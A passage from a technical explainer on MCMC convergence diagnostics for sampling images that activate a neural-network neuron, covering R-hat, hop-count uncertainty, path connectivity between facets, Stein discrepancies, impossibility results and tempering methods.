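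A researcher who monitors several quantities can require two chains to agree on all of them or on at least one. Requiring agreement on all of them would probably split the chains into small groups if the quantities were thousands of embedding coordinates, so it makes sense to choose a few coordinates that separate known kinds of image.

*Truncated Partial-Wave Analysis for η-photoproduction observables via Bayesian Statistics* (2023), a particle-physics paper, worked in the opposite order. It first clustered the chains by the region they had sampled, then calculated R-hat within each cluster of at least two chains. For images, the second step would show whether the chains in a facet have explored that facet well, even if they never leave it.

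### Counting hops between clusters

Chains that occasionally cross between facets do carry information about proportions. To extract it, a researcher can cluster the images by their embeddings, replace each image with its cluster's label and count how often each label follows each other label. Dividing the count of moves from cluster i to cluster j by the number of steps that start in i gives the transition probability pᵢⱼ. Together these probabilities form the transition matrix, which determines the fraction of time a very long chain would spend in each cluster. With two clusters, B's share is

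p_AB / (p_AB + p_BA)

Suppose a chain of 10,000 steps starts in A and visits B twice, returning to A each time. It spends 9,000 steps in A and 1,000 in B. Then p_AB is 2/9,000, p_BA is 2/1,000, and B's estimated share is 10%. If the steps were independent, the standard error would be 0.3 percentage points. But the 1,000 steps in B come from only two visits, and the length of each visit depends heavily on chance.

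Kříž, Beránek and Spiwok (2023), in *Free Energy Differences from Molecular Simulations*, worked out the uncertainty for simulated molecules that hop between two shapes. They assume that the chance of leaving a state is constant, however long the molecule has been there. The lengths of the visits then follow an exponential distribution. The estimated ratio of time in B to time in A, divided by the true ratio, follows an F distribution whose shape depends only on the number of hops in each direction. Their formula gives these 95% confidence intervals for a facet that took up 10% of the steps:

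| Hops in each direction | Possible error in the ratio, as a factor | Range for B's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 0.3% to 81% |
| 2 | 9.6 | 1.1% to 52% |
| 4 | 4.4 | 2.4% to 33% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 4.3% to 21% |
| 100 | 1.3 | 7.8% to 13% |

The chain with four hops falls in the second row. B could be a rare exception or make up half of the target, and a million steps would be no more informative if the chain still made only four hops.

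Kříž and colleagues checked the formula on random numbers that met its assumptions, and the intervals missed the true value about 5% of the time, as expected. In simulations of small folding proteins, which may not meet the assumptions, 6 of 432 intervals missed the value estimated from the whole simulation. This low miss rate is encouraging but not conclusive, because that value is itself an estimate from overlapping data.

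Heck, Overstall and colleagues developed a method that also handles more than two clusters (*Quantifying Uncertainty in Transdimensional Markov Chain Monte Carlo Using Discrete Markov Models*, 2017). They designed it for samplers that switch between competing statistical models, but a facet label can replace the model label. The method generates many transition matrices that are plausible given the observed counts, calculates the long-run shares for each and reports how much the shares vary. For the four-hop chain, it would give B a range of about 1.5% to 44%. This is slightly narrower than the range above, mainly because the method's default prior adds half a hop in each direction.

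Heck and colleagues also convert the variation into an effective sample size (ESS). In one of their illustrations, 100 independent labels had an ESS of 96, while 100 labels from a chain that seldom switched had an ESS of 8. They warn against treating labels as ordinary numbers when calculating ESS, because the result can then depend on how the clusters are numbered.

Some accept/reject rules make moves from cluster i to cluster j as frequent in the long run as moves from j to i. If the sampler uses such a rule, the estimate can include this equality as a constraint. *Estimation and uncertainty of reversible Markov models* (2015) provides estimators and error bars for such chains. The constraint helps only with three or more clusters, because with two it always holds.

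Several mistakes can make hop counts misleading:

- *Flickering labels.* An image near the boundary between two clusters may change label repeatedly without the chain going anywhere, which makes the interval far too narrow. Kříž and colleagues counted protein-folding events by eye because their distance measure did not separate the states cleanly. For images, one could count a hop only when the chain gets close to the center of the other cluster.
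- *Clusters that are too broad.* If a cluster contains several modes, the chance of leaving depends on which of them the chain is in, and the assumption of a constant chance fails. Heck and colleagues warn against merging labels before the analysis for this reason.
- *Discarding chains that never hop.* Suppose ten chains start in A. One leaves after 1,000 steps and the other nine are still there after 10,000. The estimated chance of leaving is one in 91,000 per step, counting all the time spent in A. Using only the successful chain gives one in 1,000.

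These calculations don't apply to a facet that no chain has entered, and Heck and colleagues' default settings give it a share of exactly zero.

### Looking for a path between two images

If no chain has crossed between two groups, a researcher can take one image from each and look for a path between them, a series of small changes that keeps both activation and realism high throughout.

The simplest candidate path between two images is a straight blend, which fades one into the other. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) started with a straight blend between two photographs that GoogLeNet assigned to the same class with almost complete certainty. They found the blended image to which the network gave the lowest probability for that class, then optimized it to raise the probability, moving it only at right angles to the line between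 the photographs and penalizing large changes. They connected the improved image to each photograph by a straight blend, and repeated the procedure wherever the probability still dipped.

For two photographs of jackfruit, one round was enough to keep the probability above 99.9% along the whole path. The middle image needed only a small change, at most 1% to 5% of the brightest pixel value.

Vrabel and colleagues also measured how far the probability falls along straight blends between 5,000 pairs of photographs. The median probability at the lowest point was 17%. When one image in the pair was an adversarial example, an image altered almost invisibly so that the network misclassifies it, the median was 0.25%. They could still join such pairs, but they needed more rounds of optimization.

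They found a path between every pair they tested. One pair consisted of a pattern of high-frequency noise and an artificial image that partly resembled a golf ball. Another pair came from an untrained network with random weights. They conjecture that almost any two inputs with similar outputs are connected when the input has enough dimensions, because there are so many ways around an obstacle. Their argument for untrained networks assumes that the outputs in neighboring regions are independent, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

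If paths of high activation exist almost everywhere, we learn very little about a particular neuron by finding one. The test is informative only if the images along the path must also look realistic. Most of Vrabel and colleagues' paths between photographs would probably fail that test, because a blend of two photographs looks like a double exposure and their optimization barely changes how the blend looks.

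In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) changed a photograph of a goose step by step toward a photograph of a Scottish terrier. At each step, they removed the part of the change that would affect the network's confidence in "goose", and added a small correction to keep that confidence high. The final image looked like the terrier to a person, but the classifier, a ResNet-50, still labeled it a goose with very high confidence. The method worked for every pairing of the goose, the terrier, and photographs of a meerkat, an academic gown and a cleaver. It also worked on a network trained to resist adversarial examples.

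The straight blend from the goose to the final image also kept the network's confidence high. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the resulting region as star-like, with a goose in the middle and arms reaching toward images of other classes. So a single connected region can contain many kinds of image that people would call distinct. Inspecting the two ends of a path isn't enough to check realism either, because the false goose looks like an ordinary photograph of a dog. The realism score has to come from the sampler's own prior, and a weak prior may accept such images.

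### Pulling a chain from one image to another

An optimized path may be one that no sampler would ever take. Hill and colleagues used a test closer to the sampler's own behavior when they mapped the regions of image models. They ran an ordinary chain but added a constant pull toward a chosen target image x*. For a neuron's soft target, the distribution would become

p(x) ∝ exp((f(x) + λR(x)) / T − α‖x − x*‖)

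where α is the strength of the pull. If the chain gets within a small distance of x*, its starting image and x* belong to the same group. If it goes a set number of steps without getting any closer, it has failed, and the researcher tries again in the opposite direction. Two images form separate groups only if both attempts fail.

The result depends on α, the strength of the pull toward the target. A very strong pull drags the chain across any barrier, while a very weak one can't get the chain past minor bumps within a single mode. Hill and colleagues suggest calibrating α with two images that probably lie in different modes. The researcher makes a slightly altered copy of each, then adjusts α and T until chains can travel between each image and its copy but not between the two originals.

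One study applied the method to a network trained on small handwritten digits from 0 to 3. The digits 0 and 3 each formed one group, 1 split into two groups by the direction of its tilt, and 2 split into three. Two more groups contained images that weren't digits. Counting groups would therefore have overestimated the number of digits.

Each search started from a random image, and after the first 500, another 2,000 found no new group. By the same calculation as for missing facets, any undiscovered groups together attract less than about 0.15% of random starting images, with 95% confidence. This is a better stopping rule than a fixed number of images, but it only limits the size of the undiscovered groups' basins, and a mode with a tiny basin can still hold a large share of the probability.

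Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, applied the method to color images of flowers. In earlier image models, chains produced realistic images for a while but drifted to oversaturated ones if they ran long enough, so a map of those models would mostly have described unrealistic images. The researchers therefore first trained a model with carefully tuned noise, so that its long chains stayed realistic.

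Nijkamp and colleagues then collected images near which chains tended to linger and sorted them from most to least probable. In that order, they added each image to an existing group if a pulled chain could travel between the two, and otherwise started a new group. They judged by eye that the groups corresponded to recognizable concepts.

Both maps describe models of whole datasets, but the same procedure should work for a single neuron, since Hill and colleagues point out that one of their models has nearly the same form as the target of a generator-based activation-maximization method. A researcher could apply it to the groups in a convergence graph. If a weak pull joins two groups, the chains were probably just mixing slowly. A substantial barrier separates the groups if only a strong pull joins them.

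### What a successful path proves

If the score never falls below some level along a continuous path, the path's two ends lie in one connected region above that level, which limits how high the barrier between them can be. A failed search for such a path proves much less, because a better search might find one. Hill and colleagues found that straight blends often greatly overestimated barriers that pulled chains could get around.

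A path doesn't show that an ordinary chain would find it. In a space of 150,000 dimensions, the path may be a corridor so narrow that a chain moving at random would almost never enter it. Hill and colleagues saw something like this in a model of 100 magnetic units, each pointing up or down. Most of their comparison sampler's crossings were well above the lowest barrier between the regions. In one of their digit maps, pulled chains couldn't cross two of the barriers at the chosen strength, even though those barriers were quite low. To learn how often chains cross, a researcher has to run them without the pull and count the crossings.

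Two images can also be connected by a path and still show different facets. A sampler might turn a green pepper into a red one through a series of realistic images, but Nguyen and colleagues would still count the two as separate facets. Conversely, the pulled chains could not connect the left-tilted and right-tilted 1s, although most people would call them the same digit.

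## How can every diagnostic pass while a facet is missing?

Disagreement between chains warns a researcher of a problem, but there is no such warning when every chain misses the same facet. In *MCMC Can See Can't See*, from October 2026, Daniel Matsui Smola sampled a ten-dimensional target with two Gaussian modes. Each mode holds half the probability and has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and their centers are 16 units apart. He started four Langevin chains near the center of one mode, ran each for 20,000 steps and repeated the experiment 30 times. The largest R-hat for any coordinate was 1.0023 and the smallest ESS was 4,858, so every run easily met the recommended thresholds of R-hat below 1.01 and ESS above 400, even though no chain ever reached the other mode.

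Running them somewhat longer wouldn't have helped, because fewer than one in 10¹⁵ draws from the starting mode should fall beyond the halfway point between the two centers.

The ESS also gave a false impression of accuracy. An ESS of 4,858 implies a standard error of about 0.014 for a coordinate's mean. The true mean of every coordinate is 0, but a chain stuck in one mode gives an estimate about 2.5 away, or roughly 176 standard errors.

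### Error that all the chains share

Let eₘ be the error in chain m's estimate of a mean, and ē the average of these errors over M chains. Then

(1/M) Σ eₘ² = ē² + (1/M) Σ (eₘ − ē)²

The left side is the chains' average squared error. On the right, ē² is the error they share, and the other term is their disagreement, which is all that comparing chains with each other can reveal. Smola proves the same identity for the distance between whole distributions.

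In the running example, the true mean of the embedding coordinate is 0.6:

| Where the four chains are | Average squared error | Shared error, squared | Disagreement | R-hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two in A, two in B | 14.76 | 5.76 | 9.00 | 3.6 |
| All in A | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 | 1.00 |

The chains divided between the facets have a much larger average error, but R-hat detects it. The chains in A have a smaller error that R-hat cannot detect, and adding more chains that start in A does not change that error. Geweke's comparison of early and late draws cannot detect it either, because a chain that never leaves A has the same error throughout.

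Smola also converts undetected bias into an equivalent number of independent draws. The expected squared error of an average of N independent draws is the variance divided by N. The coordinate's variance over the whole target is 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 6² = 4.24, and the squared bias of four chains stuck in A is 0.36. Their average is therefore no more accurate than the average of 4.24 / 0.36, or about 12, independent draws, even if their reported ESS is in the millions. For a coordinate of Smola's own mixture, the same calculation gives about one draw.

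His general result gives an upper bound on the ESS that a fixed list of diagnostics can certify. The bound is the largest variance among the functions he considers, divided by the square of the largest bias the list could miss.

### Why no list of diagnostics can certify convergence

A natural response is to monitor more quantities. Smola proves that no finite list is enough, even if the researcher knows every monitored average exactly. The proof constructs a chain that passes every check without having converged:

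1. Suppose the list has m monitored quantities, and a chain passes if the average of each one matches its average under the target.
2. Divide the possible images into m + 2 regions, each with some probability under the target.
3. Raise the probability of some regions and lower that of others. The total must still be 1 and the m averages must not change, which gives m + 1 linear equations in m + 2 unknowns. Such a system always has a solution other than "change nothing".
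4. Start a chain from the altered distribution. At each step, let it jump to a fresh draw from the target with probability ρ, and otherwise stay where it is.

This chain converges to the target, but at any finite time some of the alteration remains, and every monitored average is still correct.

For example, suppose a neuron has three equally probable facets, at 0, 5 and 10 on an embedding coordinate, and the researcher monitors only the mean. If nearly all of the middle facet's probability moves equally to the other two, the mean stays at 5. Monitoring the variance too would expose that change, but with a fourth facet, the probabilities could change in a way that preserves both the mean and the variance.

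The theorem also covers diagnostics that combine averages in complicated ways, as long as they use finitely many. Even an infinite list of averages can fail. For points on a circle, the averages of cos x, cos 2x, cos 3x and so on can all be correct while the average of sin x is wrong.

This rules out certainty, but the chain in the proof is not very dangerous in practice. Its autocorrelation after t steps is (1 − ρ)ᵗ. If four such chains have a combined ESS of 400, each has jumped about 200 times, and the hidden discrepancy, averaged over the run, is only about 0.5% of its initial size. If ρ is too small for that, the chains hardly move, which shows up as a low ESS. The two-mode experiment is more worrying because its chains moved freely within their mode and had a high ESS.

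### What well-chosen diagnostics still offer

Monitoring more quantities does reduce how much can go unnoticed. Smola considers a large class of smooth functions, scaled to a standard size, and finds the one whose average under the chain differs most from its average under the target. That difference is the chain's discrepancy. Some of the functions vary much more than others over the target. If the researcher monitors the m most variable ones, choosing them to be uncorrelated, and all their averages are correct, the remaining discrepancy is at most

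R√λₘ₊₁

where λₘ₊₁ is the variance of the next function in the ranking, and R measures how far the distribution of starting points is from the target. In one of Smola's examples, a uniform distribution on a circle, the limit is 0.55R with no monitored quantities, 0.11R with the best eight and 0.0055R with the best 200.

R is hard to find. If the chains start at typical images from A, R is 1/3, because A holds 90% of the target. If they start at typical images from B, R is 3. To calculate either value, a researcher needs the facets' shares, which the sampling was meant to discover. If every chain starts from the same fixed image, R isn't finite. Smola acknowledges that passing the diagnostics cannot confirm an assumed value of R.

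He also derives a bound that a researcher can recalculate during the run to decide when to stop. It has the form √(a² + b²), where a covers the monitored quantities, including the error in estimating them, and b bounds everything unmonitored. He tested it on five regression problems, using 16,384 chains and 65,536 independent draws from each target. The bound was valid in all 500 repetitions for each problem. It fell below 0.06 when he supplied the exact variances that b requires. When he estimated those variances by simulation, the bound stayed near 0.37 even after the real discrepancy had become small.

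These requirements are far beyond what is possible for a neuron. If independent draws from the target were available, nobody would need MCMC. The bound also requires many chains. In another set of regression problems, the uncertainty from having only four chains added 2.44 to the bound, which is more than the discrepancy's maximum possible value of about 1.41. Reducing that contribution below 0.10 would take more than 2,300 chains.

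Ignoring the uncertainty makes the bound easy to satisfy but unreliable. When Smola tried this with 640 groups of 64 chains, 637 groups reached his target of 0.10. In a separate check, the actual discrepancy was still above 0.10 for 198 of those 637 groups, and the result was inconclusive for another 136.

### Unlucky starting points

Smola deliberately started all his chains in the same mode, but chance can do this too. The calculation for PPGN's ten chains works for any number of chains that never leave the facet where they start:

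| Share of starting points in the facet's basin | Chance that four chains all miss it | Chains needed for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 5 |
| 25% | 32% | 11 |
| 10% | 66% | 29 |
| 1% | 96% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 2,995 |

Four chains, the usual minimum, are therefore likely to miss any facet whose basin contains a tenth of the starting points or less.

A single chain that reaches B also becomes harder to notice as the number of chains grows. If one chain out of 29 settles in B and the rest in A, R-hat on the embedding coordinate is about 1.5. With one out of 299, it is about 1.06, which would pass the older threshold of 1.1. The researcher would have found the facet but might not notice without comparing the chains in pairs or looking at their images.

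Nobody seems to have measured basin sizes for a neuron's facets. In activation maximization, optimizers that start from different random images often end at similar ones. This may mean that a few basins attract most random starts, in which case the others could easily contain less than 1% of them. Chains have noise that optimizers lack, but at low temperatures the noise makes little difference to where they end up.

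Margossian and Gelman (2023), in *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?*, show how R-hat depends on the starting points. As with nested R-hat, they separate the variation caused by different starting points from the rest. When a Langevin process moves from one Gaussian distribution to another, the variation from starting points shrinks at the same rate as the squared bias. R-hat can then serve as an indirect check on the bias, which they say has no good direct estimator.

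That relationship no longer holds when every chain starts in A's basin. The bias is still 0.6, but the starting points add almost no variation. Margossian and colleagues therefore say the argument holds only if the starting points vary widely.

It isn't obvious how to satisfy this condition with images, because wide variation in pixels doesn't guarantee wide variation across basins. Two images of random noise differ in almost every one of their 150,000 or so numbers, so they are far apart in pixel space. But a network may respond to them in nearly the same way, and both may lead to the same facet.

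### Comparing the draws with the target

All these failures arise because R-hat compares chains only with each other. Stein discrepancies compare the draws with the target. They don't need the unknown normalizing constant in p(x) because they use only the gradient of the log probability, s(x) = ∇log p(x), which a Langevin sampler already calculates at every step.

In one dimension, the method relies on the fact that, for any suitably smooth function g,

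average of [g(x)s(x) + g′(x)] = 0

whenever the draws come from p. For a standard Gaussian, s(x) = −x. Choosing g(x) = x turns the expression into 1 − x², whose average is zero only if the average of x² is 1. If the draws are too tightly clustered and x² averages 0.5, the result is 0.5. A Stein discrepancy is the largest such result, ignoring its sign, over a whole class of functions g.

This looks like the check that R-hat lacks, but it also fails when modes are far apart. In the running example, the slope along the embedding coordinate is

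s(x) = −x + 6r(x)

where r(x) is the fraction of the probability density at x that comes from B. At the center of A, r(x) is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the slope is almost exactly what it would be if B didn't exist. Slopes show how probability changes near each draw. To learn how high a distant peak is, one would have to follow the slope across the gap between the modes, where there are no draws.

Wenliang and Kanagawa (2020), in *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions*, calculated how small the Fisher divergence can be when the draws miss a mode. This divergence is half the average squared difference between the slopes of two log densities. It was 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ when the draws missed one of two equal modes, and 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ when they missed a mode with 99.9% of the probability. Both values are smaller than the divergence between two standard Gaussians whose means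 differ by just 0.01, which is 5 × 10⁻⁵.

Wenliang and Kanagawa prove that Stein discrepancies have the same problem, because the Fisher divergence limits how large they can be when the functions g have a standard size. *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (2026) shows that the Fisher divergence is itself a Stein discrepancy for a particular class of functions.

In *Using Perturbation to Improve Goodness-of-Fit Tests based on Kernelized Stein Discrepancy*, Liu, Duncan and Gandy (2023) applied a standard Stein test, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, to 1,000 independent draws from only one half of an equal two-mode mixture. Once the modes were six or more standard deviations apart, the test rejected the draws only about 5% of the time, as often as it would have rejected draws from the full mixture. Two variants of the test did similarly badly. The facets of the running example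 are also six standard deviations apart, and B's absence would be even harder to detect because B has only 10% of the probability.

Liu and colleagues also prove that the number of draws needed to detect the missing mode grows at least as fast as e^(Δ²/64), where Δ is the separation. This lower bound is very loose, since it is less than 2 at Δ = 6, where 1,000 draws were not enough in their experiment. They greatly improved the test by first making the draws jump between modes, but this requires locating the modes.

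### A prior that leaves the facet out

Even a perfect comparison with the target distribution would not detect a facet that the target excludes. If a generator cannot produce images of B, then B has zero probability under the target. The chains can then converge completely, with an R-hat of 1 and an accurate ESS, without revealing that the neuron responds to B.

A prior can also make a facet extremely rare without excluding it. If two facets produce the same activation, their relative probabilities depend only on the prior. Suppose a generator's prior makes B a million times rarer, relative to A, than it is in the running example. B's share of the target then falls from 10% to about one part in nine million, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require about 27 million independent draws. This could happen with a neuron that responds to both dogs and medical scans if the generator's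 training images included very few scans.

Some learned priors may also give facets the wrong proportions. Score matching, one way to train a model of images, adjusts the model until its slopes match those of the training data. This minimizes the Fisher divergence, so it has the same blindness. As Wenliang and Kanagawa point out, when a model fits each isolated mode well, the proportions between the modes can change almost arbitrarily without noticeably affecting the fit. The denoising autoencoder in PPGN also approximates the slope of a log prior, so its proportions may be unreliable for the same reason.

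Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in stages, learn slopes at many noise levels. Heavy noise merges the modes, so the slopes at those levels contain information about the modes' proportions. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) argues that this may not fully solve the problem, because the modes can still be separate at intermediate noise levels and the training objective averages over all levels. It also shows that matching higher derivatives doesn't help. *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues, 2026) notes that diffusion models often appear to cover every mode yet may get the proportions wrong, but its title reports a more favorable result. It is therefore too early to assume that a diffusion prior is right or wrong about how common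 each facet is.

People can also build networks whose visualizations deliberately mislead, and good sampling is no protection against that.

### What no diagnostic of the draws can detect

R-hat, ESS and Stein discrepancies are only some of the possible checks. The October 2026 paper *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions*, by Austin Brown, has a result that covers any diagnostic calculated from a sampler's output. It concerns independence samplers, which draw each proposed image from a fixed distribution without regard to the current image. If w(x) is the target probability of x divided by its probability under the proposal distribution, the sampler moves from x to a proposed image y with probability

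min(1, w(y)/w(x))

Brown notes that people use such samplers to correct the output of generative AI. A feature visualizer could likewise propose random images from a generator and accept or reject them according to their activations.

Suppose two targets are identical except in one region, where one has a facet and the other doesn't. If both samplers use the same proposals and the same random numbers for their accept/reject decisions, they produce identical chains until a proposal lands in that region. If none does, every diagnostic gives the same result for both, although one sampler has converged and the other has missed a facet.

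The missing facet can even hold most of the probability. Suppose it appears in one out of every million proposals, but its activation is 20 points higher than that of other images. At T = 1, the target distribution multiplies its odds by e²⁰, which gives it 99.8% of the probability. Four chains of 20,000 proposals each would still have a 92% chance of never proposing an image from it.

Brown also calculates how long an independence sampler has to run. In high dimensions, the logarithm of the required number of steps is approximately the relative entropy between the target and the proposal distribution, which is the average of log w(x) over the target. If both are Gaussians in 100 dimensions with independent, unit-variance coordinates, and their means differ by 1 in every dimension, the sampler needs about e⁵⁰, or 5 × 10²¹, steps. Brown shows how to estimate the number in advance for some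 statistical models, but for a neuron, the relative entropy depends on facets the researcher may not know about.

The comparison of two targets also applies to Langevin chains. If two targets have the same slopes and relative probabilities everywhere outside a facet, chains with the same starting points and the same noise are identical until one enters the facet. Smola's chains never entered the second mode, so no statistic computed from their draws could have revealed it.

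### Could a program analyze the chain instead?

Besides the draws, a researcher has the network, the prior and the sampler's code, which together define exactly how the chain moves. Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2018) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time* that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no program can use this information to check convergence efficiently for every chain.

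They make the task fairly easy. The program receives the complete rule for moving from one state to the next, the starting state and a number of steps t. It only has to distinguish a chain that is already close to its target after t steps from one that is still far away after ct steps, where c can be 10, for example. "Close" means a variation distance somewhat below 1/4, and "far" means one somewhat above it. Variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The program also receives a guarantee that the chain will come within 1/4 of its target by a later time t_max.

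The difficulty depends on the exact question:

- *For a known starting state*, the task is at least as hard as every problem in a class called SZK, which researchers believe includes problems that no efficient program can solve.
- *For the worst possible starting state*, it is coNP-hard. An efficient solution would also solve problems such as proving that a large logical puzzle has no solution.
- *Without the guarantee about t_max*, and with t allowed to be exponentially large, it is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time.

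The first of these results applies only when the guarantee is fairly loose. If "close" means a distance below 1/8, "far" means above 3/8, and c is 10, then t_max has to be at least about 140 times t. In practice, guarantees are usually much looser than that, if they exist at all. Bhatnagar and colleagues give the example of a chain on 2¹⁰⁰ states, where nobody may know whether the chain mixes in 1,000 steps or 2⁵⁰.

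These results are about the worst case. The proofs allow any chain that a circuit can describe, including ones that encode difficult puzzles, and a particular neuron's chain may be much easier to analyze. But finding facets is more demanding than the task in the theorem, because a chain that has explored A thoroughly and never found B is at a variation distance of only 0.1 from the target and would count as close.

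### Do these failures matter on ordinary problems?

The statisticians who developed and promoted these diagnostics don't claim that the diagnostics prove convergence. Vehtari and colleagues write that the behavior of MCMC after a finite time "can be almost arbitrarily bad", and *maybe its time to let the old ways die* (2019), a post on Gelman's blog, describes R-hat as a diagnostic, not a proof. They defend R-hat on the grounds that it works well on the problems people usually have. In *A centipede many times over* (2010), Gelman wrote that mixing does not imply convergence but a lack of mixing "surely reveals a problem", and that running several chains had exposed such problems for him many times.

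Even the developers of Stan have disagreed about how often R-hat misses something. In the mailing-list thread *The estimated Bayesian Fraction of Missing Information is* (2016), Goodrich and Gelman disagreed about whether to show users other warnings when R-hat is good. Goodrich argued that R-hat can be close to 1 before the chains have explored the whole distribution. Gelman replied that this could happen but shouldn't, because incomplete exploration ought to show up as poor mixing.

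Margossian and Gelman add that the fear of a hidden mode can justify running a sampler forever. In their example, a model of an influenza outbreak at a British boarding school, the diagnostics were too cautious. With 4,000 draws, all five runs estimated a median recovery time of 1.85 days. With only 40 draws, the estimates ranged from 1.79 to 1.86 days, which is close enough for any medical purpose. R-hat was still above 1.01 in three of the five short runs, although longer runs indicated that the chains had nearly converged.

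That is good evidence for problems like the influenza model, but a neuron's target is probably not one of them. Gelman himself drew the distinction in 2010, in response to Charles Geyer, who worked on genetics models with multiple modes, where chains can get stuck in unreasonable places. Gelman worked on smaller problems in social science, where he expected to recognize an answer far from the truth. Someone looking at a neuron's images can't rely on that, because a hundred clear pictures of dog faces look like a sensible result whether or not the neuron also responds to human faces.

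The diagnostics can still be useful when a target has several modes. If Smola had started each chain in a randomly chosen half of his target, all four would have landed in the same half only 12.5% of the time, so R-hat would have revealed the problem in seven runs out of eight. The size of the smallest basin matters most, and here each basin would hold half of the starting points.

A researcher can estimate how much a pass should change their mind. Suppose they initially think a neuron is equally likely to have only facet A or both A and a facet B, and that chains cannot cross between facets. Suppose also that R-hat gives a warning if and only if some chains reach B and others don't. If B's basin contains 10% of the starting points, four agreeing chains lower the probability that B exists from 50% to 40%. If the basin contains only 1%, the probability falls to 49%. With 29 agreeing chains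 and a 10% basin, it falls to about 5%.

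## Can tempering reach facets that ordinary chains miss?

Chains that start in A's basin miss B because they almost never get through the low-scoring images between the two facets. Raising the temperature T makes crossing easier. If every path from A to B dips at least 20 points below the peak of A, a chain crosses at a rate of roughly e^(−20/T) per step. At T = 1 the rate is e⁻²⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so one crossing takes around 500 million steps. At T = 5 the rate is e⁻⁴, or about 0.018, so one crossing takes about 55 steps.

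A chain at T = 5 samples a flattened version of the target distribution, so tempering methods use high temperatures to move between modes and low ones to draw the images used in the visualization. They can find facets that ordinary chains miss, but mostly facets that still have a reasonable share of the probability at high temperatures.

### Annealing and tempering

Simulated annealing starts a chain at a high temperature and gradually lowers it, as LDAM's users can do by hand. It does not preserve the target distribution, because where a run ends depends on the temperature at which the chain stopped crossing between facets. Suppose facets A and B have the same shape, but B has 10% of the probability because its peak is ln 9 ≈ 2.2 points lower. At T = 2, B's share is 25%, so if crossings stop at about that temperature, about a quarter of the runs end in B. This bias would help a researcher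 who only wants to know whether B exists, but it gives the wrong proportions.

Sequential Monte Carlo corrects for this by cooling many chains together, weighting each one, and replacing low-weight chains with copies of high-weight ones. *Time-complexity of sampling from a multimodal distribution using sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) gives conditions under which the method's running time grows only polynomially. With few chains, however, most of the final images may come from copies of the same few chains.

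Simulated tempering lets a single chain move up and down a ladder of temperatures. Let β = 1/T be the inverse temperature and E(x) the energy, which is minus the combined score f(x) + λR(x). From time to time the chain proposes a move from β to a neighboring level β′, keeping the same image, and accepts it with probability

min(1, (K(β′)/K(β)) exp(−(β′ − β)E(x)))

The constants K make the chain spend about equal time at each level. Nobody knows them in advance, and *Weight-Preserving Simulated Tempering* (Tawn, Roberts and Rosenthal, 2018) warns that methods for estimating them can give misleading results.

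Parallel tempering, also called replica exchange, avoids these constants by running one chain at every level simultaneously. Each chain takes ordinary MCMC steps at its own temperature. Every so often, the sampler proposes that two neighboring levels i and j swap images, and accepts with probability

min(1, exp((βᵢ − βⱼ)(Eᵢ − Eⱼ)))

Suppose the chain at β = 1 holds an image that scores 40 and the chain at β = 0.5 holds one that scores 44. The sampler always accepts a swap between them, because it moves the higher-scoring image to the colder chain. If the hotter chain's image scores 36 instead, the sampler accepts the swap with probability e⁻², or about 14%.

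In both parallel and simulated tempering, the images at the coldest level follow the target distribution, so the researcher keeps those and discards the rest. Woodard, Schmidler and Huber (2009), in *Conditions for rapid mixing of parallel and simulated tempering on multimodal distributions*, write out the joint distribution of images and levels that each method leaves unchanged. As with any MCMC method, the match to the target is guaranteed only in the limit of infinitely long runs.

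Tempering can converge much faster than an ordinary chain. Son (2026), in *Rapid convergence of tempering chains to multimodal Gibbs measures*, studied targets with two wells, or regions of low energy. As the target temperature ε falls, the convergence rate of an ordinary Langevin process shrinks exponentially in 1/ε. Son proves that the rate for parallel tempering shrinks no faster than about ε¹¹, even when the locations of the wells are unknown. But this bound also contains a factor that shrinks exponentially with the range of the energy. The bound describes how running time grows as the target gets colder, but not how long a run on images would take.

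### What should an image sampler heat?

Jiang and colleagues' formula heats the prior too, so images at the hot levels are mostly noise. For the linear neuron with λ = 4 and T = 5, pixels have a standard deviation of 1.1, although valid values only run from 0 to 1. An image that moves down from such a level is effectively a new random start, so repeated descents may keep leading to the same facet, as restarts of activation maximization often do.

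Heating everything also takes many temperature levels. Neighboring levels must overlap enough for the sampler to accept swaps, so their spacing must shrink in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. *Polynomial Mixing Times of Simulated Tempering for Mixture Targets by Conductance Decomposition* (2025) describes this dependence as probably unavoidable. For the linear neuron, a ladder from T = 1 to T = 5 that accepts about 23% of swaps needs around 270 levels for an image of CaffeNet's size and about 45 for a code of 4,096 numbers.

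Zhou and colleagues' form, p₀(x)exp(βf(x)), gives a better temperature ladder because its hottest level, β = 0, is the prior. The prior cancels out of the swap rule, so the images affect it only through their activations. If a linear neuron's mean activation rises from 0 under a Gaussian prior to 50 under the target, five or six levels are enough, regardless of the number of pixels. If the researcher can draw independent images from the prior, the hottest chain has no barriers to cross.

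Two recent methods do something similar with image generators. In *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment*, Oh, Kim and Lee (2026) sampled the random noise from which the generator FLUX.1-schnell makes an image. They replaced the activation with a reward, such as how well the image matches a requested layout or number of objects. They ran four chains, attempted swaps between them every few steps, and compared the results with the highest-reward chain from a set of four independent ones. Each set of four chains had a budget of 1,000 reward evaluations.

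Tempering reduced the average error from 2.46 to 1.73 on difficult counting prompts but raised it from 0.76 to 0.96 on easy ones. It seems to help most when good images are hard to find, although each group had only 30 prompts. These scores measure image quality, not variety, so they are only indirect evidence about coverage.

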